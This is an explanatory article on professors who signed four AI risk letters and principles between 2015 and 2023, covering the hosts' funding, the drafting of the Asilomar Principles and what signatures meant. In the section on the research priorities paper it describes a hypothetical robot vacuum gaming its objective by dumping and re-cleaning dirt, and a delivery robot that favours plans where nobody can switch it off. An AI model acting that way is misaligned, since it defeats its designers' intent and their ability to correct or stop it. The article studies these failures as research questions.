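# Academic signatories of AI risk open letters and principles, 2015 to 2023

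## What are the four documents, and what does signing one mean?

Between 2015 and 2023, university professors signed four public documents about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), alongside company executives, engineers and thousands of other people. The Future of Life Institute published three of the documents, and the Center for AI Safety published the other. Both are American nonprofits.

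The four texts vary greatly in strength. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) (the 2015 letter) recommends little beyond research on making AI systems reliable and useful to society. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are 23 short rules for the field from a conference at Asilomar, California. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) (the pause letter) calls on AI laboratories to pause training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement) is a single sentence that puts human extinction from AI in the same class of problem as pandemics and nuclear war.

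| Document | Released | Host | Length | Main claim | Request | Signatures now shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2015 letter | January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | About 450 words | AI research is progressing steadily and will probably affect society more and more | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | 11,251 |
| The Asilomar AI Principles | January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | 23 principles, about 610 words | Advanced AI could change the history of life on Earth, and nobody should assume a low ceiling on its abilities | Safe systems under human control, benefits for all, no race that cuts corners on safety | 5,720 |
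| The pause letter | March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | About 590 words, without notes | Laboratories are racing to build systems that nobody can reliably control | A halt of at least six months in training models beyond GPT-4; failing that, a government moratorium (a temporary ban) | 31,810 |
| The extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | 22 words | AI carries some risk of human extinction | That the world make reducing this risk a priority | More than 350 at release |

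An academic signatory is someone who holds or held a university research or teaching post. Many of them also worked in industry. The 2015 list, for example, gives the affiliation of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as "University of Toronto and Google Inc." Many academics also signed a separate 2015 letter on autonomous weapons.

Two of the dates on the Future of Life Institute's website are months too late. Its page for the 2015 letter is dated 28 October 2015, but the institute released the letter in January, the month of its conference in Puerto Rico. Its page for the Asilomar AI Principles is dated 11 August 2017, but the principles came out in January. *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk on 31 January, reports that they already had signers, and the Future of Life Institute's *State of California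 Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) also gives January. The date of the pause letter is uncertain by only a week. Its page is dated 22 March 2023, while *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March.

The signature totals are less reliable than their precision suggests. A PDF of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made on 5 May 2023 lists 27,565 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) gives "over 33,000", which is more than the website shows now. Visitors can add their names to the pause letter and to the Asilomar AI Principles through a web form, so the totals mostly measure how widely each text spread and are a poor measure of expert opinion. The institute once published a breakdown for the principles of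 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, so about a third of those signatories were researchers.

The extinction statement began with a much smaller and more closely checked list. The Center for AI Safety reports in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it verified signers by email or personal contact. On the day of release, Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

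### The two hosts and their money

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Five people founded it in 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a scholar at Tufts University. According to the institute's *Our people* page, the same five still make up the board. Elon Musk funded its first research grants with a $10 million donation in 2015. According to its *Finances* page, its largest donor "by far" is Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, whose 2021 gift was worth about $665 million. Part of that gift serves as an endowment. The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than half of it on grants to other organisations. It takes no money from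 AI companies or governments. Tallinn has been both a donor and a director, and takes part in decisions; the institute states that no other donor influences its positions. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the institute denies any affiliation with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, or with longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present choices. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, nonetheless lists $1.9 million in funding for the institute from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with roots in the movement.

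The Center for AI Safety is younger and has depended far more on a single funder. It is a San Francisco nonprofit that does technical research, trains and supports new researchers, and lobbies for safety standards. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, co-founded and directs it. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022, about half a year before the extinction statement. The same page lists a further $4.0 million for general support in 2023 and $1.4 million for a philosophy fellowship and research prizes. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) records another $1.87 million to cover roughly a year of operations. The four grants total about $12.5 million.

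Open Philanthropy helped to fund both hosts, and in 2023 the Future of Life Institute also listed a small grant of $22,000 to the Center for AI Safety. The four documents are therefore not independent warnings, since organisations with overlapping aims and a common funder wrote them and sought the signatures. But these ties between organisations don't show that money led any professor to sign.

### Existential risk, superintelligence and alignment

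These texts do not define some of their terms. The Asilomar AI Principles refer to "catastrophic or existential risks" in Principle 21 and "superintelligence" in Principle 23, and signers had to interpret both terms themselves.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow would qualify, even if everyone survived it. The extinction statement is narrower than much of the related writing because its one sentence concerns only extinction.

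Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can do nothing else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who signed the 2015 letter, did much to bring both terms into use, and the pause letter cites his book *Superintelligence*.

An AI system is aligned if its goals and behaviour fit what people want or value. Principle 10 comes close to defining this when it says that designers should be able to assure that highly autonomous systems "align with human values throughout their operation". The 2015 letter has a plainer version, that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". These standards differ, because a system that carried out a fraudster's instructions would do what its user wanted but violate most people's values.

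The three ideas form one argument. If a system were much more capable than the people overseeing it, and its goals differed from theirs, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off, and the damage could be permanent. A signer of the Asilomar AI Principles did not have to believe that this was likely. Under Principle 21, precautions against risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact", which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Someone who thinks the probability is tiny can sign that and conclude that small precautions are enough.

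### Three meanings of a signature

Signing a document can mean at least three things. The signer may agree with every sentence, may support the request but find some of the reasons poor, or may simply want people to pay attention to the subject and sign because this document is available.

The best direct evidence on which of these the signers had in mind is *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a course paper by two MIT students who emailed 143 early signers of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Few agreed with every sentence. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who had also signed the 2015 letter, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer had not read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, thought it obvious that nobody agrees with everything in such a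 document. He had weighed the letter up and found that on average it matched his views.

Support for the request was more common, though almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope that a six-month pause would follow. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it wise to step back and let everyone breathe. James Koppel went further than the letter and thought that no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop at all. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University signed even though he thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

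The remaining motive for signing is to draw attention. Alan Winfield signed because "we need to draw attention to AI's extraordinary risks", but he expected regulators rather than a thousand signatures to make the difference. Many of the other signatories gave Struckman and Kupiec similar reasons, whether they wanted to reach companies, politicians or the public.

The 37 people interviewed are a poor sample of the more than 30,000 signers. Only about a quarter of those contacted replied, the students deliberately wrote to nearly every early signer connected with MIT, and people with reservations may be keener than most to explain their signatures. The survey therefore can't show what share of signers held each attitude. But the interviews do establish that some well-informed people signed the letter without believing it, so a signature alone doesn't show that the signer believed the letter.

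The weakest reading of a signature is therefore often the safest. Someone who accepts every sentence of the pause letter also backs the pause, and someone who backs the pause presumably wants the subject discussed, but the reverse doesn't follow. On any of the three readings, thousands of people wanted more attention to the risks of large AI models. But they did not all expect catastrophe, or even want this particular pause, as some signatories have explained on the record.

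A signature on a single sentence ought to be easier to interpret than one on a longer text, because there is far less to disagree with. Suppose, for illustration, that a signer has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing with each of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, independently of the rest. The chance of agreeing with all 23 is then 0.95 to the power of 23, or about 31 per cent. The true figure would be higher, because someone who agrees with one principle is more likely to agree with the others.

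At least one person signed the extinction statement without believing that AI posed a risk of human extinction. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, explained this in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a blog post written two days after the statement's release. He had read the statement as a comparison that placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear weapons as something to take seriously without panic, and had thought the word "extinction" less important. News coverage emphasized that word, and Schneier quoted headlines from the *New York Times* and the BBC to show how they differed from what he had meant. The Center for AI Safety had encouraged the stronger reading with a press release headed "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the risk, while the statement itself is about priorities. On the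 page that hosts the statement, the Center describes a more modest aim of opening up discussion and letting people know how many experts take the most severe risks seriously.

The weakest reading understates the commitment of signers who fully agreed with the text. Bengio, for example, explicitly endorsed the six-month pause at a press conference, so it would be a mistake to treat his signature as a bid for attention. For a named professor, other statements are therefore much better evidence than the signature. The weakest reading is appropriate for the many signers who have no other statements on record.

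Even if signing the 2015 letter meant agreeing with all of it, a professor could have signed it and still thought existential risk from AI was a fantasy. The letter doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, only "potential pitfalls" and research that could help to avoid them.

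## How did AI professors move from scepticism in 2009 to a joint letter in 2015?

Eight of the earliest signers of the 2015 letter had belonged six years earlier to a panel that thought runaway AI was unlikely and wanted the public to hear that. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, convened the panel in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society for AI researchers. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, counting the chairs. They include Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso. After months of email and phone calls, 19 of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which the organisers chose partly to echo the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA held there.

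*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel's members were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. They also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The subgroup that examined these fears suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and why scientists felt comfortable. The report doesn't explain that comfort in detail. The closest it comes to a reason is a remark that AI had progressed gradually, at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

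The same scientists did want more research on better methods for understanding and verifying what complex computer systems might do, and some of them wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion. The other two subgroups dealt with nearer-term problems, such as privacy, criminals who might build malware that learns about its victims, and legal liability when an autonomous system causes harm.

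Pressure from outside the field was one reason for the panel. Horvitz told The New York Times, in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that AI scientists would have had to make some sort of statement sooner or later, and he compared the ideas of technologists who awaited superhuman machines to the Rapture. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told the paper that the meeting had changed his thinking. But he now particularly wanted to speak out about the amount of data that companies and others collect about people's lives, an issue that has little to do with superintelligence.

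### Why opinion moved

The eight panellists who signed early were Horvitz, Selman, Mitchell, Thomas Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Alan Mackworth, David Parkes and Margaret Boden. Their names are on the list of about 110 early signers that *AI Magazine* printed with the Future of Life Institute's letter. The other 17 are not on it, though some may have signed later.

The best available account of the change is *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides of a talk Selman gave in January 2015 at the Puerto Rico conference that produced the letter. According to Selman, the warnings that the 2009 panel considered had come from outside AI, and researchers found them alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. They favoured careful study but saw no great urgency. Five years later, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear.

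Better perception could affect views of superintelligence because it made older AI techniques more useful. For decades, researchers had written programs for planning, reasoning and search that needed a description of the world from some other source. Such a program could work out how to move a cup from a table to a sink, but only if someone had given it the cup's location. Even Stanley, the 2005 self-driving car that Selman associated with Thrun, drove around "blind". Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to these older techniques, and Selman expected the combination to be "a game changer".

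The neural networks behind this improvement used ideas from the mid-1980s that had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman acknowledged that nobody had predicted the advance and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. Having failed to foresee its own progress, the field had less reason to trust the panel's earlier estimate that radical outcomes were unlikely. Selman still listed large unknowns, including common sense. He gave the example of a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", where a reader has to work out that "it" means the table.

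Selman offered no survey to support the phrase "a good fraction", so the size of that fraction is unknown. But he had co-chaired the sceptical panel, so he was well placed to see the change, and others gave a similar explanation. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, attributed the letter's timing to sudden progress on problems such as image and speech recognition.

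There was also a good deal of publicity, which Selman's slides omit. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and Etopia News (2015) partly credited the book with a surge of public warnings from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. AI researchers could hardly ignore these warnings, even if they thought them mistaken. Also in 2014, Horvitz set up a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University and included loss of control among its topics. His reasons do not suggest that he had changed his mind. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced. He also wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", which is quite close to the panel's advice of 2009.

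### The Puerto Rico conference

The conference took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, CSER and Jaan Tallinn paid for it, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. Horvitz and Selman sat on the 11-member scientific organising committee with Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of Padua, Peter Norvig of Google and the three founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought a year earlier.

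The programme gave half a day each to economics, the route to human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke on the intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who had popularised the idea of a technological singularity, joined the discussion afterwards. The 2009 AAAI panel had thought the public needed reassurance about ideas like Vinge's. Five of its members (Mitchell, Dietterich, Selman, Boden and Parkes) also attended the conference.

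Most of the AI researchers there guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to the news site Pressenza. The organisers had invited them to discuss this subject, so their guesses are weak evidence of what the rest of the field thought.

### What the letter asserts

The organisers circulated the letter at the conference, according to a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's research group at Oxford. The first of the letter's four paragraphs is a short history of recent AI research that ends with successes such as speech recognition and machine translation. The signers then observe that once a technique has commercial value, small improvements are worth large sums, and investors pay for more research. The boldest forecast in the Future of Life Institute's text is a hopeful one, that the eradication of disease and poverty is "not unfathomable". The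 signers then ask for more research, which they call important and timely.

The letter does not mention extinction or any other specific harm. The signers do not ask anyone to stop anything, call on governments to act or say when human-level AI might arrive. They describe the pace of AI research mildly, as "progressing steadily", whereas Selman had told the conference that progress "appears to be accelerating dramatically".

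A member of the 2009 panel could already have agreed with nearly all of the 2015 letter. The panel had wanted research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and the letter cites the panel as a forerunner. By 2015, professors felt more urgency and were willing to associate with the futurists from whom they had distanced themselves in 2009. The president of AAAI signed the letter alongside Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of superintelligence. The letter therefore shows that these professors now thought the subject respectable.

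### The research priorities paper

The letter refers readers to a longer paper, which has the same title, for examples of the research it recommends. Russell, Daniel Dewey (a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute) and Tegmark wrote the paper. János Kramár and Richard Mallah, both of the Future of Life Institute, had a large part in the first draft, and Dietterich, Horvitz, Parkes and Selman were among those who commented.

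Much of the paper deals with familiar problems such as unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. Its technical core is a division of robustness into four problems:

- Verification asks whether the engineers built the system correctly, according to its specification.
- Validity asks whether they wrote the right specification in the first place.
- Security is about keeping out people who would manipulate the system.
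- Control asks whether people can still fix a badly built system once it is running.

A robot vacuum cleaner shows how verification can succeed while validity fails. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Suppose ψ is "clean up as much dirt as possible" and the robot can empty its own container. The robot does best by repeatedly dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again, which satisfies ψ but leaves the floor no cleaner. The remedy is to specify a clean floor instead of a quantity of dirt. No proof could have revealed the mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "what we actually wanted" to check ψ against. A proof can also fail to help because φ is false, as when a car meets a road unlike any its designers assumed.

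The control problem leads to the argument that later writing on existential risk relies on most. Suppose a delivery robot scores one point for each parcel and can deliver 100 more today. If someone switches it off halfway, it scores 50. A program that picks the plan with the highest score will favour plans in which nobody reaches the switch, even though its designers never gave it a goal of survival. The same reasoning applies to almost any task, since a system that is switched off can't finish one. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark call systems that don't behave this way "corrigible", and suggest looking for goals or decision procedures under which a system would not try to avoid shutdown.

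Writing down everything people care about looks hopeless. The authors give the example of how hard it would be to turn a whole body of law into a mathematical function. They suggest that a system might instead learn preferences by watching what people do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. This method assumes that the person being watched is rational or nearly so. But people procrastinate and make mistakes, and a system that took all their behaviour at face value would wrongly infer that they wanted the results.

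The paper discusses superintelligence only in a short passage at the end of its technical sections. It quotes the 2009 panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research, and includes the questions about loss of control from Horvitz's Stanford study. It does not estimate how likely such an outcome is.

### The signers and the journal

CSER announced on 11 January 2015 that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the joint letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) names Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz, Norvig and the three DeepMind founders among the signatories.

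The early signers who worked on AI held some of the most senior posts in the field. Dietterich was president of AAAI, and Horvitz, Mitchell and Mackworth were former presidents. Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the European coordinating committee for AI. Russell and Norvig had written the standard textbook. Moshe Vardi edited *Communications of the ACM*, Dan Roth edited the *Journal of AI Research*, and Leslie Kaelbling of MIT had founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun also signed. Their work on neural networks had led to much of the progress that Selman described.

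These signatories may not hold typical views, but it would be hard to call them outsiders, which is how the panel had seen the people who raised the alarm before 2009. The early list also included famous scientists from other fields, such as Hawking and the physicist Frank Wilczek, who brought prestige but no special knowledge of AI.

The number of signatories grew more than fiftyfold in a week. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported in *Artificial intelligence research call* that more than 4,000 people had signed by 18 January. The total was nearly 7,000 when *AI Magazine* went to press and over 8,000 by early 2016. The magazine's editor noted that the signers included many AAAI fellows, but also students, artists, filmmakers and journalists.

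AAAI's *AI Magazine* published the Future of Life Institute's letter as a letter to the editor in its winter 2015 issue, which also included the research priorities paper. This put the letter in front of AAAI's members in the same year that their president had signed it, though it did not make the letter AAAI's official position.

### Musk's gift and the grants

On 15 January, Musk announced a gift of $10 million for this kind of research. Siegel (2015) quoted him in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Musk had signed the letter and spoken at the conference, so the professors' signatures can't have introduced him to the subject, but they were his public reason for the gift.

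The Future of Life Institute ran a grant competition with roughly $6 million from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, which contributed after deciding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied, and on 1 July the institute announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the first round at $6.5 million, and the institute does not explain the difference.

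Much of the money went to universities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Bostrom was to receive $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total, for a research centre on AI policy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes this as a joint grant to the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER. Other winners included:

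- Russell at Berkeley, for work on learning human values.
- Dietterich at Oregon State, for systems that notice when a situation is unlike anything their designers foresaw, and then act cautiously or ask for help.
- Veloso at Carnegie Mellon, for systems that explain their decisions to people.
- Wendell Wallach at Yale ($180,000), for workshops on the control of autonomous machines.
- Vardi at Rice ($69,000), for a meeting on AI and the future of work.

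Veloso sat on the 2009 panel but was not on the early list of signers. Most of these projects would make sense to someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away.

Several professors thus signed a call for research and then received money to do it. Academics do tend to favour research funding for their own fields, but the first 70 or so people signed before Musk announced the gift. Some of them could still have hoped for funding, since Musk, who was very rich and interested in the subject, had been at the conference. However, a $69,000 grant for a meeting is a poor reason for the editor of a leading journal to misstate his views.

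Open Philanthropy thought well of the competition but also criticised it. The institute had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and several applicants considered withdrawing because the sums seemed too small for the effort. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Perhaps partly for this reason, deep learning was under-represented among the winners. This was a serious gap because deep learning was the main technical advance that had changed researchers' minds.

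### Objections from inside the field

Some of the sharpest doubts about catastrophe came from signatories. On 26 January, about two weeks after the letter's release, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), the sitting president of AAAI and a former one, published *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. They considered doomsday scenarios closer to science fiction, but accepted that the field had work to do on the risks of relying on AI. Readers disagreed about how dismissive they had been. One person who quoted the article on the forum LessWrong later replaced the post's heading with *(misleading title removed)*.

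The passage quoted there compares fears of superintelligence to the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Dietterich and Horvitz imagine a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and a car that does so at 300 miles an hour, driving over pedestrians. They put an out-of-control superintelligence in the same class of failures, in which people instruct a machine incorrectly. Their comparison makes the fear sound ordinary, but it describes the same fault as the vacuum cleaner's, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argue that such faults could do more harm as systems become more powerful and autonomous. So the two sides agreed on how a disaster would happen and differed mainly on whether anyone would build a system powerful enough for such a fault to matter.

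In October 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz returned to the subject in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, an article for *Communications of the ACM*. They named five classes of risk, four of which do not require superintelligence. WinBuzzer listed the five as bugs, cybersecurity, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, control shared between people and machines, and effects on the economy.

Dietterich made two further objections in July, in a statement to Etopia News that welcomed the grants. He disliked the idea that AI would one day overtake humans as if intelligence were a single quantity, like temperature. Computers were already far better than people at arithmetic and far worse at many other things, and he expected them to surpass people on more dimensions but perhaps not all. This is a good argument against picturing a moment when a machine "wakes up", but a weaker one against danger, because a system that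 was superhuman only at planning and hacking could still do great harm.

Dietterich added that ordinary software bugs can also make people lose control of a computer. In 2015 people could usually regain control by interrupting the program or rebooting. But he noted that hardening computers against attackers may also make them harder to stop when something goes wrong. This supports the letter's request, since research on verification and control would help with both kinds of failure.

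A more common objection was that human-level AI was too far away to worry about. Ó hÉigeartaigh largely accepted the premise, writing that most experts thought it at least decades off and possibly centuries, but he replied that the time was needed to learn how to understand and control such systems. One reply in Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's paper is that confident experts have been badly wrong before. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This example is selective, since many optimistic forecasts about AI have also failed. But the paper only needed to show that the chance of achieving human-level AI was not negligible, and failed forecasts in both directions are a reason for uncertainty.

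Their other reply is an analogy with home insurance, which people buy although their house will probably never burn down. If *p* is the probability of a loss *L*, a precaution that costs *c* is roughly worth buying when *p* × *L* > *c*. For a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing a $300,000 house, *p* × *L* is $300 a year. But an insurer pays out if the house burns, whereas research done in 2015 might be useless for the systems people eventually build. The test therefore has to include *q*, the probability that the research prevents the loss, and becomes *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*. Open Philanthropy considered a low *q* the most significant risk of its grant. If the possible loss is very large, a programme of a few million dollars could be worthwhile even with a small *q*, but the analogy would not justify a costly measure such as halting research.

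Some critics called the agenda "anti-AI", which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark "vigorously contest". Horvitz had also worried in 2014 that public anxiety about machines might slow or shut down research that could benefit humanity. The letter's hopeful tone was partly a response to this worry, as was the choice of projects, since nobody proposed funding a halt to research. Open Philanthropy considered whether attention to AI risk would lead to counterproductive regulation, and expected its grant to make such regulation less likely on balance.

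## How were the Asilomar AI Principles agreed, and what do they bind anyone to?

The 2015 letter called only for research. The Future of Life Institute wanted guests at its next conference, Beneficial AI 2017, to agree on how people should develop and use AI. They met at Asilomar from 5 to 8 January 2017, straight after a workshop for researchers funded by the institute.

The drafting began well before the Asilomar conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps, cut the list down to a set of draft principles and sent the attendees a survey. Attendees suggested changes and extra principles, and the organisers revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed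 the new draft. They improved some principles, added others and in several cases produced competing versions of the same one. Finally, the organisers surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each of the final 23 principles had the support of at least 90 per cent of attendees.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, signed partly because of this method. He told the institute's interviewer, Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview* that Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE had already published their own lists, and that the field needed "a meta-analysis" to consolidate them.

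The group discussions were less orderly than the method. The blogger Scott Alexander described one lunchtime discussion in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). At his table, a Harvard professor explained the moral reasoning behind each draft and led the group to what seemed, in hindsight, the obviously correct answer. Friends at other tables told him that some people had rolled their eyes at the project and others had become very emotional. Alexander found this funny because he thought most of the drafts were "generic platitudes".

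### Who attended

Published attendance figures conflict. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) gives 146. *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I* (2017), a notice from IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, gives 150. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critique of the principles, gives over 1,000.

The figure of 1,000 attendees is a mistake. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the conference page, names the people in the group photograph and those who missed it. It has 157 entries, including nine local organisers. Without the organisers the total is 148, close to the official figure. The list omits Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who spoke at the conference. Blue and Hogan may have confused the attendees with the AI researchers who signed the principles, of whom there were 1,273 by the end of 2017.

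Many of the attendees were professors of computer science, including Bengio, Russell and Rossi. At least seven had belonged to the sceptical panel of 2009: Boden, Dietterich, Etzioni, Mitchell, Ng, Selman and Veloso. There were also philosophers, economists, lawyers, UN officials, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Industry leaders included Musk, Larry Page of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI. A fair number of attendees worked professionally on the risks of superintelligence. Most of those present were American or European. Alexander recalled that they realised they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers, a real gap for a meeting intended to prevent an international race.

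### What a 90 per cent rule selects for

If all 146 attendees answered the final survey, a principle needed 132 supporters, so any 15 people could block it. According to Slate Star Codex, many of the AI researchers present were publicly sceptical of superintelligence, so a principle that called it likely would probably have failed. One that called it impossible would probably have failed too, because Bostrom and his colleagues would have voted against it. The rule favoured principles that people could accept whatever they believed about the facts, and the easiest way to write one was to leave out probabilities, dates and names. Where two versions competed, the milder one had an advantage. This is an inference from the rule and the wording of the final list, since the institute's account doesn't include the failed versions or the votes.

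The rule also doesn't measure how important supporters considered each principle. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he thought some of the principles were much more important than others and found the list "a bit unsatisfying" because it didn't prioritize them.

The rule required 90 per cent support for each principle, so the vote alone can't show how many attendees agreed with the whole list. If 14 people had opposed each of the 23 principles, there would have been 322 objections, or more than two per attendee, and it's possible that nobody would have accepted the list in full. The real objections presumably overlapped a good deal.

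The 90 per cent was a share of people chosen by the Future of Life Institute, which describes its conferences as "invite-only". Critics object that this format excludes the public, and they say the same of the 1975 conference. The invite-only format also makes the vote weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. The vote does show that people who disagreed sharply about superintelligence could accept the same statements about it.

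### The 23 principles

The list has three parts. The first five principles concern research issues, such as funding for work on beneficial AI and good relations between researchers and policymakers. The next 13 concern ethics and values, including safety, privacy, human control, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons. Many of these 13 apply to systems that existed in 2017. The last five concern longer-term issues and distinguish the principles from the 2015 letter.

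In the annual report, Tegmark wrote proudly that the letter was worded "in vague terms", while the principles "had real teeth" because they explicitly mentioned recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and existential risk. He meant that they were frank, since the list has no penalties. Putting these terms before a group that included many sceptics did take some frankness, but the principles that contain them call for less than the terms suggest.

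Principle 22 covers recursive self-improvement, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion. Systems "designed to" do this in a way that could lead to rapid growth must be under "strict safety and control measures". This is one of only three principles that use the word "must", but it allows people to build such systems and doesn't specify the measures or who should check them. Because it covers only systems "designed to" improve themselves, a company whose engineers used one AI model to help build the next could argue that it had never designed such a system.

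Under Principle 23, people may build superintelligence only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for everyone's benefit. Lin thought this might be the most ambitious principle, because people would first have to work out which ideals they share. The Future of Life Institute later took a much stricter position in its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. A company could believe it was satisfying Principle 23 while doing what the 2025 statement would forbid.

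Principle 5, on avoiding a race, asks teams to "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Alexander's notes explain why this is hard. Suppose two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to finish gains an enormous advantage. Testing takes time, so a team that tests may lose to one that doesn't, and both will probably skip it. Both might prefer that they both test, but neither can safely do so without some way to check that the other is testing too. The principle calls for cooperation but provides no way to achieve it. The philosopher Susan Schneider made a similar point about the neighbouring principle on trust and transparency, telling Conn (2017), in *Susan Schneider Interview*, that it was "a nice ideal" but that some organisations, including governments, might not follow it.

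Principle 21 ties precautions against catastrophic and existential risks to their expected impact. Lin agreed in general but worried about the arithmetic. He imagined a risk to everyone in the world with a probability of 0.000001 per cent, or one in 100 million. With roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, that means about 75 expected deaths, which would hardly justify a huge programme. But counting a trillion possible future people as well raises the expected loss to about 10,000 lives, and with larger assumed populations it soon exceeds that of any ordinary danger. Signers could therefore agree on Principle 21 but disagree about the right precautions by a factor of thousands, depending on which people they count.

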